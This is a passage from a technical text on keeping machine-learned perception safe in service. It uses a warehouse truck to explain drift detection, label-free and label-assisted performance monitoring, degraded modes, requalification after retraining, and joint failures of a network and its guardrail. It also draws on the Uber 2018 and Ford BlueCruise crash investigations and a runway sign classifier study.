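Raising the threshold h makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. For independent, normally distributed values, a single sum with h = 4 gives a false alarm about every 336 days on average and detects a lasting change of one standard deviation after an average of 8.4 days. With h = 5, false alarms are about 930 days apart and the average delay is 10.4 days. Running the second sum too roughly halves the time between false alarms. The two extra days of delay hardly matter for ageing lamps, but CUSUM is too slow to protect against a sudden brake failure, which needs a fixed limit that triggers an immediate response.

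Both methods need a suitable reference. If the warehouse has skylights and the engineers recorded the reference in June, the truck will raise an alarm every December. They can avoid this by storing a separate reference for each season.

### What a small device can store and compute

CUSUM needs one stored number for each quantity and a few arithmetic operations a day, so it runs on any microcontroller. The two-sample test needs more memory. For 32 features stored as 4-byte numbers, a window of 200 values takes about 26 kB and a reference of 1,000 values takes 128 kB. Replacing the reference with a 20-bin histogram for each feature reduces the 128 kB to about 2.6 kB, with some loss of precision.

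Images take up far more space. Two hundred uncompressed colour frames of 640 by 480 pixels occupy 184 MB. The truck can therefore calculate its statistics on board and save only a small random sample of images, which it sends to a server while it charges. People can label that sample, which makes it more useful than the statistics alone.

### Why drift need not reduce accuracy

Brighter lamps would change the brightness of every frame and trigger both tests, but they might also make people easier to see. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, reports a measured example. A model that predicted income from 1994 US census data was 9.5 percentage points more accurate on data about women than on the reference data, which described men.

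The study counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 percentage points, the smallest drop it can distinguish from chance with 1,280 samples. A shift classed as "benign" may therefore still reduce accuracy. The truck's requirement N1 allows failures in only 1 per cent of frames, so a drop of 3 points would be serious. The engineers would need roughly 30,000 independent labelled samples to detect a one-point drop by the same method.

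Accuracy can also fall when the inputs hardly change. If the staff receive new grey uniforms, only a small part of each picture changes, and the average brightness may stay the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers commonly use input drift in place of measured performance, even though the two are only weakly correlated.

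### Estimating performance without labels

Labels are often missing in service because nobody records the correct speed for each frame. Importance weighting can estimate performance without them by reweighting old test results to match current conditions. Suppose the truck's network failed in 0.5 per cent of bright test encounters and 3 per cent of dim ones. When 10 per cent of encounters were dim, the overall failure rate was 0.75 per cent. If half are dim now, the estimate rises to 1.75 per cent.

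This calculation assumes that a dim frame today is like a dim frame in the old test. That may be true if the frames are dim because the lamps have aged. But if the lens is dirty, the dirt may also hide people, and the old results do not show how the network performs in that case.

Leest and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a model that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, or because a database fault records active customers as inactive. The researchers simulated both and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed and false detections. They compared importance weighting with optimal transport, which assumes that the customers are the same and only the recording has changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate:

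| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was true and otherwise did worse than assuming no change. These numbers come from customer data and cannot be used to predict the errors for a camera, but the truck's engineers face the same ambiguity when frames become darker. They could find out whether the camera or the warehouse has changed by placing a test card at the charging station, lit by its own checked lamp, since the card would look darker only if the camera had changed.

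The network's average confidence can also serve as an estimate of its accuracy. An average of 97 per cent over a week gives an estimated accuracy of 97 per cent. This works only if confidence matches accuracy in the new conditions, and a network can be confidently wrong, for example about a visitor in a grey coat.

Newer methods try to raise alarms only for harmful drift. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two of them. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first model's errors. The method by Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm for extreme shift or concept drift.

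No label-free method can detect every harmful change. If a site lowers the permitted speed near people, the camera images and the network's proposals stay the same. The proposals are now wrong in many frames, but no statistic based only on the network's inputs and outputs can detect these errors.

### Detecting harmful drift through disagreement

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use disagreement between several versions of a network as a sign of harmful drift. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

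1. During training, the developers fit a last layer that describes a range of plausible outputs. By sampling from it, they obtain many slightly different versions of the network's answers.
2. Before release, they repeatedly draw a batch of familiar inputs, calculate how often each sampled version disagrees with the main network, and store the highest rate for each batch.
3. In service, the device calculates the same rate for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the rate is unusually high compared with the stored ones.

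The device needs no training data and does not retrain anything, so Nguyen and colleagues consider the method suitable for small computers. They tested it on three datasets where a change was known to reduce accuracy, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 10 per cent:

| Data and change | Detected with 10 inputs | With 20 | With 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
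| Everyday photographs, collected again in a slightly different way | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images with different staining and equipment | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results were noisy. The detection rate for heart disease fell when the batch grew from 10 to 20 inputs, and even with 50 inputs its standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points. A rival method that fine-tunes networks during monitoring did better with 50 photographs, at 83 per cent, but it needs the training data on the device.

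Testing for drift alone has limits. In 2019, Rabanser and colleagues compared several drift detectors and found that two-sample tests on a classifier's outputs worked best. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a test of this kind, given 50 inputs, detected 87 per cent of the changes in tissue images but only 12 per cent of those in photographs.

D3M's guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change. Its sampled versions differ only in the last layer, so if earlier layers have learned to recognise vests instead of people, every version may make the same mistake. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent means that a truck checked once a day would raise a false alarm about every ten days. This is acceptable if an alarm prompts an engineer to inspect some images, but too frequent if it stops the truck.

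### Correcting the estimate with a few true labels

A small number of true labels removes most of the guesswork. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with automatic labels. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

automatic estimate on many unlabelled inputs + (true error rate − automatic error rate) on a few labelled inputs

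Suppose a large model on a server labels 10,000 of the truck's frames, and by those labels the truck's network is wrong in 5 per cent of them. Staff label another 200 frames and find the network wrong in 4 per cent, whereas the server's labels for the same frames give 6 per cent. The server therefore overestimates errors by about 2 points, and the corrected estimate is 3 per cent. This estimate is correct on average even if the server's labels are poor, but poor labels make it less precise. An adjustable weight lets the method rely less on the server's labels when they are poor.

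Every day, the method calculates a cautious lower limit on the average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original error rate plus a tolerance. Engineers can set the probability of any false alarm to, say, 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. A conventional test run daily with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year. Zhang and colleagues note that methods without labels can give a similar guarantee only under hard-to-check assumptions about the network's confidence.

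An alarm based on the average error rate since release reacts slowly when a product has a long history. If the network had an error rate of 1 per cent for 300 days and then jumped to 5 per cent, the average would take another 100 days to reach 2 per cent, even with perfect measurements. The truck's engineers could restart the average every month, but they would have to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the restarts.

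### How much accuracy networks lose over time

Networks degrade at different rates. In 2022, Vela and colleagues reported that 91 per cent of the combinations of model and dataset they tested lost quality over time. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on general internal medicine records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days, then tested it on successive six-month periods. The data changed, but accuracy hardly fell, and the D3M monitor raised few alarms. Accuracy fell clearly when they trained a network on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included more and more patients of other ages.

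These are hospital records rather than readings from an embedded device. The tissue images are closer to the truck's situation because the change came partly from different imaging equipment. Simulated sensor faults can also greatly reduce performance, as frosted-glass blur did for Dario and colleagues' runway network. But a simulation does not show how quickly a real lens reaches that condition, so engineers still need measurements from machines in service.

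Such measurements are not yet routine for cars. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that wear, software updates and changes in use affect a vehicle's sensors and software over its lifetime. However, it describes in-service safety assessment of automated driving systems as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### When the guardrail's assumptions become false

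The guardrail's constants can also become outdated. If worn brakes reduce the deceleration from the assumed 3 m/s² to 2 m/s², the truck can no longer stop in time, as on the wet floor described earlier. At the permitted 4.67 m/s it needs 7.3 metres to stop, so it hits an obstacle 6 metres away at about 2.3 m/s. The code still meets its requirement and passes every test, because the tests use the same outdated constant.

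At the truck's top speed of 5 m/s, the half-metre safety margin is enough until wear reduces the deceleration to about 2.7 m/s². Several small faults together can use up the margin sooner. For example, the truck could stop in time if its deceleration had fallen to 2.8 m/s² or if its range sensor read 0.3 metres too long, but not if both happened. An obstacle that appeared to be 6 metres away would then be 5.7 metres away, the truck would need 5.76 metres to stop, and it would hit the obstacle at about 0.6 m/s.

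Engineers should therefore list the guardrail's physical assumptions and arrange a regular check for each:

| Assumption | Possible change | Regular check |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver 3 m/s². | Worn pads, new tyres, heavier loads | Brake hard from 2 m/s on a marked strip at the start of each shift |
| Braking begins within 0.4 s. | A sticking valve, a software update | Record the time from the sensor reading to the first loss of speed |
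| The range sensor is accurate. | Dirt, a bent mounting | Measure a fixed marker at the charging station |
| Obstacles are stationary. | More people and forklifts in the aisles | Review near misses and count moving objects |

In the brake test, the truck stops in 0.67 metres at full deceleration and in 1 metre if wear has reduced deceleration to 2 m/s², a difference that is easy to measure. Ordinary stops are less informative because they rarely use the brakes' full force.

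The guardrail could also use the latest brake-test result in its formula. A measured deceleration of 2 m/s² would reduce the speed limit at 6 metres to 3.96 m/s. The code should reject any value above the original 3 m/s², so that a faulty measurement cannot raise the speed limit above what the designers intended.

EASA asks for similar planning in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. Developers must identify the data they need to record to check that their design assumptions still hold, and define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. The agency suggests updating the original safety assessment with data from service, which would show whether safety margins are shrinking. For the truck, this could mean entering each month's worst brake-test result into the original stopping-distance calculation.

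### Degraded modes and how to test them

An alarm is useful only if something happens afterwards. Stopping immediately is excessive when the cause is a slightly darker aisle, so engineers define degraded modes, in which the truck continues with less speed or fewer tasks. Possible responses include:

| Trigger | Response | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A drift alarm of unknown cause | Limit speed to 1.5 m/s and notify an engineer | Replay recordings with reduced brightness and check when the limit takes effect |
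| A poor image of the test card | Keep out of dim aisles until someone cleans the lens | Cover part of the lens, then order the truck into a dim aisle |
| The network stops responding | Brake to a standstill and ask a worker to drive the truck to a parking bay | Stop the inference program at random times and measure how long staff take to arrive |
| A failed range sensor, or braking below 2 m/s² | Stop and stay there | Disconnect the sensor while the loaded truck is moving, and separately enter a failed brake result |

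Each mode needs its own requirements, because reduced operation is not automatically safe. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², a truck limited to 1.5 m/s still needs about 1.2 metres to stop. A truck can reliably keep out of dim aisles only if its position estimate is reliable, and a handover requires a trained worker nearby, which the night shift may not have. Even a stopped truck can be dangerous if it blocks a fire exit.

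Engineers also have to test the transitions between modes. If a second fault occurs while the truck is already in a degraded mode, the more restrictive response must apply. The truck should not return to normal after just one good reading. It could wait for several good readings, as the pendulum experiment did with its second threshold, or for an engineer's approval.

EASA separates the neural-network component's operating domain from that of the whole system. If an input is outside only the component's domain, other functions should maintain the intended behaviour. For example, if the lamps fail, the truck could follow a wall slowly by laser. If the truck leaves the warehouse, the whole system is outside its domain. It can no longer perform its task and needs monitoring, alerts and a procedure that keeps people safe.

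### Requalifying a retrained network

Retraining can correct covariate shift or concept drift, but it is a poor response to a dirty lens, because the new network would learn to work with dirt and might perform worse once somebody cleaned the lens. Leest and colleagues therefore propose estimating how much performance each repair would recover before deciding what to repair, since the size of a fault in the data may not match its effect on the model.

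If retraining is the right response, an impact analysis shows which evidence the developers must replace. For a network with the same architecture and new weights, it might reach these conclusions:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Performance tests | Repeat them all |
| Proofs and overflow limits | Recalculate them with the new weights |
| Comparison of trained and deployed model | Repeat it |
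| Input and drift monitors | Relearn the normal feature values, reset the thresholds and test again |
| Code review and timing analysis | Keep them if the code, compiler and hardware are unchanged |
| Guardrail verification | Keep it if the interface and physical assumptions are unchanged |

Developers can easily overlook the monitors when they replace a network. A monitor that uses the old network's features may flag every output of the new network's layers as unfamiliar, or fail to flag inputs that it would have rejected with the old network.

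Regression tests check whether a new version of a network has lost abilities that the old one had. Suppose the old network fails in 70 of 10,000 independent test encounters and the new one fails in only 50, but failures in the 1,000 encounters with crouching people rise from 10 to 30. Of those 1,000 encounters, 25 that the old network passed now fail, and 5 that it failed now pass. If the two networks were equally good at detecting crouching people, a split at least this bad would occur about once in 6,000 comparisons. The developers should reject the new network, even though it fails less often overall.

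Staged release limits the harm from errors that the tests missed. In the first stage, often called shadow mode, the new network runs beside the old one, and the truck records the new network's proposals without using them. This requires enough memory and processing time for two networks. Shadow mode also cannot fully show how the new network would perform in control, because the old network still chooses the speed and so affects what the camera captures next.

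The developers can then release the new network to a few trucks before the rest. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that it makes fewer than one dangerous proposal in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without one. One truck working eight hours a day would take 375 days, while 20 trucks would take about 19 days. The trucks should keep the old network and its matching monitor so the developers can restore both if the new version fails.

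### Rules for updates in aviation, cars and medical devices

EASA told Halldale that its current proposal does not permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers must retrain offline and introduce each new model through a controlled, documented change. Operators would have to monitor performance indicators and keep records that investigators can trace. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), similarly recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which is trained before release, from "learning" AI, which adapts in service and needs additional oversight.

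Practical instructions are still scarce. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes guidance for the operating phase as vague or dependent on processes that developers and operators define themselves. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA lists drift and degradation among the topics that authorities may ask applicants about, but sets no detection limits or test intervals.

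*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) has a clause on measures during operation, which covers field data, the evaluation of risks found in the field, and periodic re-evaluation of the safety argument. The clause lists retraining together with renewed validation, approval and deployment, so a manufacturer should treat new weights as a new release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer may submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the agreed methods.

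A similar plan for the warehouse truck could let the developers retrain the network with new images from the same camera model and operating domain, as long as the retrained network passes N1 separately in every listed condition. A different camera would fall outside the plan and need a new assessment.

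## Testing the network and the guardrail together

A network and a guardrail can each pass all their own tests and still fail in the same encounter, because the same conditions may cause both to fail. Suppose the truck's network makes a dangerous proposal in one of every 1,000 encounters with a person, and the guardrail misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur in one encounter in a million.

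Now suppose the warehouse has a cold store, and fog forms at its door. Five per cent of the network's failures happen in this fog, where droplets scatter the range sensor's laser light and the guardrail misses half of the dangerous proposals. Elsewhere it still misses one in 1,000. The probability that both fail in an encounter is then

0.001 · (0.05 · 0.5 + 0.95 · 0.001) ≈ 0.000026

This is 2.6 in 100,000, or 26 times the rate for independent failures.

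Testing the network and the guardrail separately would probably not reveal the problem. The numbers fit a warehouse where only one encounter in 10,000 is foggy and the network fails in half of those. Fog then raises the guardrail's overall miss rate from 1 in 1,000 to only 1.05 in 1,000, and about three-quarters of test series with 3,000 encounters would include no fog.

Engineers often calculate such rates with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to a hazard. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a fault tree for a network that detects runways. The analysis gave the network DAL C and a permitted failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per approach. Two networks that each fail once in 100 approaches could together meet such a limit if their failures were independent. But if one in ten of each network's failures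 also affects the other, both fail together once in 1,000 approaches, ten times the limit.

### Looking for shared causes

Engineers can start by listing everything that could affect both the network and the guardrail. For the truck, the list would include the power supply, the chip, the clock, dirt, fog and mistakes in the requirements. Using different technology for the two parts does not remove every shared cause of failure. If the range sensor's beam is a metre above the floor, it passes over a crouching person, and the network may also miss that person because it was trained on too few images of people crouching.

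To measure how much the guardrail's failures depend on the network's, engineers collect encounters in which the network failed and count how often the guardrail missed the dangerous proposal. If it missed 10 out of 400, its miss rate in those encounters is 2.5 per cent, even if its overall miss rate is 0.1 per cent. Supporting a rate below 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 network failures without a miss. If the network fails once in 1,000 encounters, collecting that many failures would take about 3 million encounters, so engineers have to search for failures in simulation or stage them.

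A safeguard that works as intended can also cause a joint failure. In the runway-alignment system that Paul and colleagues analysed, each of the three networks has an input filter that rejects images unlike the training data, and the network produces no output after a rejection. If unusual light reaches all three cameras, all three filters may reject their images at once, leaving the aircraft without steering data. Paul and colleagues class that loss as catastrophic. Measurements of SMIRK showed that its monitor made the combined system miss more people by rejecting correct detections of a construction worker.

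### Simulation, replay and hardware in the loop

Bensalem and colleagues recommend analysing and testing the whole system first and the learned component second, because studying the component alone may overlook risks from its interactions with other parts. Engineers can test the whole truck in several ways:

| Setup | Real parts | Useful for | Cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Software | Thousands of rare or dangerous encounters in which the truck reacts to every command | Sensor errors that the simulator leaves out, timing on the truck's computer |
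| Replay | Software and recorded sensor data | Responses to real light, dirt and reflections | What happens after the guardrail changes the speed |
| Hardware in the loop | The truck's computer and software | Delays, crashed programs, power failures and wiring errors | Real tyre grip and brake wear |
| Driving tests | The whole truck | Stopping distances with real loads and floors | Rare events, because each run takes so long |

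In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a simulator sends artificial sensor signals to the truck's computer. It reads the computer's motor commands, calculates how the truck would move, and updates the signals in real time. The test can reveal, for example, that the guardrail runs late whenever the network loads its weights, which a simulation on a workstation would not show.

Replay has much the same weakness as shadow mode. If the guardrail reduces the speed during a replay, the next frame still shows what the truck recorded at its original speed. Engineers can count the moments when the guardrail would have intervened, but they can't tell whether the first intervention would have been enough.

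A simulator can also make the failures of the network and the guardrail look independent when they are not. If its fog blurs the camera images but leaves the laser readings perfect, the guardrail will stop the truck in almost every simulated foggy encounter. Running more encounters would not correct this, because the simulator omits the effect of fog on the laser. Engineers should therefore measure both sensors in real fog before they rely on the simulated result.

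### Injecting faults

Waiting for the network to fail takes too long, so engineers also replace its output with a wrong one and observe the response. This is called fault injection. Nesti and colleagues did it when they doubled their rover's speed commands, and Tsai and Hariri when they gave simulated cars faulty instructions. A plan for the truck might include these faults:

| Fault | Example | Expected response |
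|---|---|---|
| Late output | A proposal arrives 200 milliseconds after its deadline | The watchdog triggers the fallback |
| Frozen output | The inference code hangs, and 4 m/s stays in memory with an old counter | The watchdog triggers the fallback |
| Frozen input | The camera driver repeats one image while the network keeps producing new outputs | A check for repeated images triggers the fallback |
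| Invalid output | NaN, infinity or −3 m/s | The guardrail triggers the fallback |
| Plausible but wrong output, person ahead | 4 m/s with a person standing 3 metres ahead | The guardrail limits the speed to 2.85 m/s |
| Plausible but wrong output, person to the side | 4 m/s past a person who is about to step out from a rack | None, because the range sensor measures a clear aisle |

The frozen image is easy to overlook because the inference code keeps computing new outputs from it, so the counter increases and the watchdog detects nothing wrong. In the last row, all the code meets its requirements, but only the network could have slowed the truck. The engineers have to record that case as a hazard the guardrail does not protect against, not as a passed test.

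For each fault, engineers count missed interventions and measure the average and longest times the truck takes to reach a safe state. At 4.5 m/s, the truck should stop within 1.9 seconds, with 0.4 seconds for reaction and 1.5 seconds for braking. If one run takes 0.7 seconds longer because the fault occurred while the fallback was returning control to the network, the truck travels about 3 metres further. Engineers should therefore inject faults at top speed, with a full load, in turns and during changes of control. They count needless interventions separately, in long runs without faults.

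These counts do not give the accident rate in service, because the engineers choose the faults and the conditions. Suppose they inject 3,000 dangerous proposals in clear air and the guardrail misses three, or 0.1 per cent. In the warehouse with the cold store, the guardrail misses about 2.6 per cent of the network's real failures, because some of them occur in fog. When engineers inject a wrong output, they therefore also have to reproduce the conditions that would have caused it.

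Zheng and colleagues argue that even a network with excellent benchmark results can be part of a system that does not fail safely, because information about uncertainty may be lost between perception, planning and control. They propose a written contract for each interface that states the component's assumptions and the properties its output should have. The component would have to report "unknown" when its assumptions no longer hold. The truck's engineers could test this by covering the camera and checking that the planner receives "unknown" instead of "clear".

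### The Uber crash in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had converted the car, a Volvo, and installed its own driving system. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

| Time before impact | Classification of the woman | System's response |
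|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Alternates between unknown object and vehicle | Predicts that she will stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Predicts at first that she will stay still, then that she will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
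| 0.2 s | Bicycle in the car's path | Sounds a warning and plans to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The path predictor discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. The car therefore measured her crossing the road for more than four seconds but did not predict that she would enter its lane.

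Uber introduced the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over, but the system did not warn the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision without decelerating at more than 7 m/s² or increasing the deceleration by more than 5 m/s² each second. Reaching 7 m/s² at that rate takes 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left when the system recognised the emergency. If it could not prevent the collision, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

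The car was then travelling at about 70 km/h and was a little over 20 metres from the woman. Local police found that it could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, excluding any delay in the brakes. The car hit her at 63 km/h. By this rough calculation, immediate full braking would have made the impact much slower.

The Volvo's own emergency braking could not intervene because Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash with its own system active, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and slowed to below 16 km/h before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors,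 so these results may be too favourable.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the operator wasn't watching the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had inadequately assessed risks and supervised its operators, and that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but even that many trips can include very few people crossing at night away from a crosswalk.

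The engineers might also want the truck to confirm an obstacle for one second before braking. They would then have to increase the reaction time in the braking formula from 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, which lowers the speed limit at 6 metres from 4.67 to 2.92 m/s. If they left the formula unchanged, the delay check and the speed limiter could both pass their own tests, but the truck would stop too late.

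### Two Ford crashes in 2024

A 2026 NTSB report describes two crashes in which Ford cars with BlueCruise, a hands-free driver-assistance system, engaged hit stationary vehicles at night. The cars were travelling at about 120 and 117 km/h, and three people in the other vehicles died.

BlueCruise includes adaptive cruise control, which can brake, and the cars also had a separate emergency-braking function, but neither braked. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control was designed to ignore stationary vehicles so that it would not brake suddenly for signs and bridges. The emergency braking had no such limit, but it required high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle under most of the conditions present in the crashes. The same scene therefore caused both functions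 to fail, and multiplying their average failure rates would have greatly underestimated the risk.

The driver was the remaining safeguard. A camera triggered a warning when the driver looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, watching the road only 4 per cent of the time.

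The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to drivers who did not respond, partly because they relied too much on the automation. It also criticised Ford for letting drivers use BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off, although it did not list this as a cause of either crash. Car makers generally use trained networks to recognise vehicles in camera images, but these findings mostly concern the rules and thresholds around that recognition, so a test of the network's accuracy would not have covered them.

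### The Runway Sign Classifier

Designers sometimes check a perception network with a second network because no conventional method can do it. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) tried to reach DAL C this way for a system that reads airport signs from camera images. The system could warn pilots or brake automatically if the aircraft was about to pass a holding-position sign without permission. An earlier version only displayed signs to the pilot and needed DAL D, the level of Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function.

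The researchers made the two networks as different as they could. One had a main section of 19 layers and located signs in a single step, while the other had 50 layers and first proposed regions that might contain a sign. Different people developed them in different programming languages, using images from different flight simulators. The researchers argue that, because of these differences, each network needs only DAL D, even though the system as a whole is at DAL C.

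A conventional monitor compares the class and bounding box that each network gives a sign. It measures the match between the boxes as

IoU = area of overlap / total area covered by the two boxes

If the classes differ or the IoU is below 0.32, the monitor marks the result as invalid. This limit is loose enough that two identical square boxes still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width. The researchers chose the limit to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time, and did not base it on how large an error the aircraft could tolerate.

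Dmitriev and colleagues then examined 23 objectives that DAL C adds to DAL D. They report meeting 14 directly and covering 4 by testing the models instead of the final code. For the remaining 5, they rely on the architecture. These include traceability to low-level requirements and structural coverage, which conventional methods cannot provide for a network. Their detailed table supports this argument for only 4 of the 5. The fifth concerns the exchange of data and control between parts of the program. They say conventional analysis could cover it, but they left it out of the study.

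Most importantly, the study does not measure how often both networks make the same mistake. The monitor cannot detect an error when both networks miss a sign or assign it the same wrong class. Using different designers, programs and images makes shared errors less likely but does not establish how rare they are. The second network also had an average precision of 100 per cent on its test set, which therefore cannot be used to find errors that the two networks share.

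The image data have gaps too. The requirements list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position, which makes 1,296 combinations. The published traceability table covers 552 images. The counts for the four weather labels add up to 480, so 72 images apparently have no weather label. Only 48 show snow. Even if all 48 were independent test images and the system classified every one correctly, they would support only a claim that its failure rate in snow is below about 6 per cent.

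All the images came from simulators, and the researchers did not run the networks on aircraft hardware, although their requirements call for two different kinds. The study shows how an applicant could organise a DAL C argument, but it does not test the central assumption that failures are independent.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case makes such assumptions visible. It begins with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each one and the assumption that connects the evidence to the claim. For the truck, the main claim might be that it strikes a person less than once in 10 million operating hours in a named warehouse. Part of the argument could look like this:

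| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The guardrail limits the speed correctly. | Static analysis, MC/DC tests, timing bounds | The brakes deliver 3 m/s² and obstacles are stationary. |
| The network slows the truck near people. | Separate test results for each condition | The test encounters resemble those in the warehouse. |
| The truck runs the model that the developers tested. | Test vectors, checksums | The compiler and hardware have not changed. |
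| The network and guardrail rarely fail together. | Fault injection, replay of network failures | The tests include all important shared causes. |
| The other assumptions remain true in service. | Brake tests, drift monitoring | Staff respond to alarms and repair faults. |

Reviewers can then question each assumption and work out how much depends on it. The earlier estimate of one accident in about 10 million hours, for a network that makes one dangerous proposal every 100 hours, holds only if the guardrail's failures are independent of the network's. If shared causes raise the guardrail's miss rate from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 of the network's real failures, the expected time between accidents falls to 100,000 hours. Better static analysis would not correct this, so the engineers should focus on finding and removing shared causes, for example by adding a radar that works in fog.

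Paul and colleagues build their argument in a similar way. Each of their three claims, Intent, Correctness and Innocuity, depends on several premises, and engineers must provide evidence for each premise. Some of the premises concern other parts of the aircraft. For example, the component that prepares the images must treat them identically in development, final testing and flight. Engineers verify that component and the flight management system separately, using existing standards where possible.

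All three claims must also refer to the same context. If the truck's developers tested the network only in aisles without fog, while the guardrail's engineers assumed that the network would slow down in fog, each team's evidence could be sound but the combined argument would be wrong. The developers would have to exclude foggy areas from the truck's operating domain and enforce that limit, or show that the network or the guardrail works in fog.
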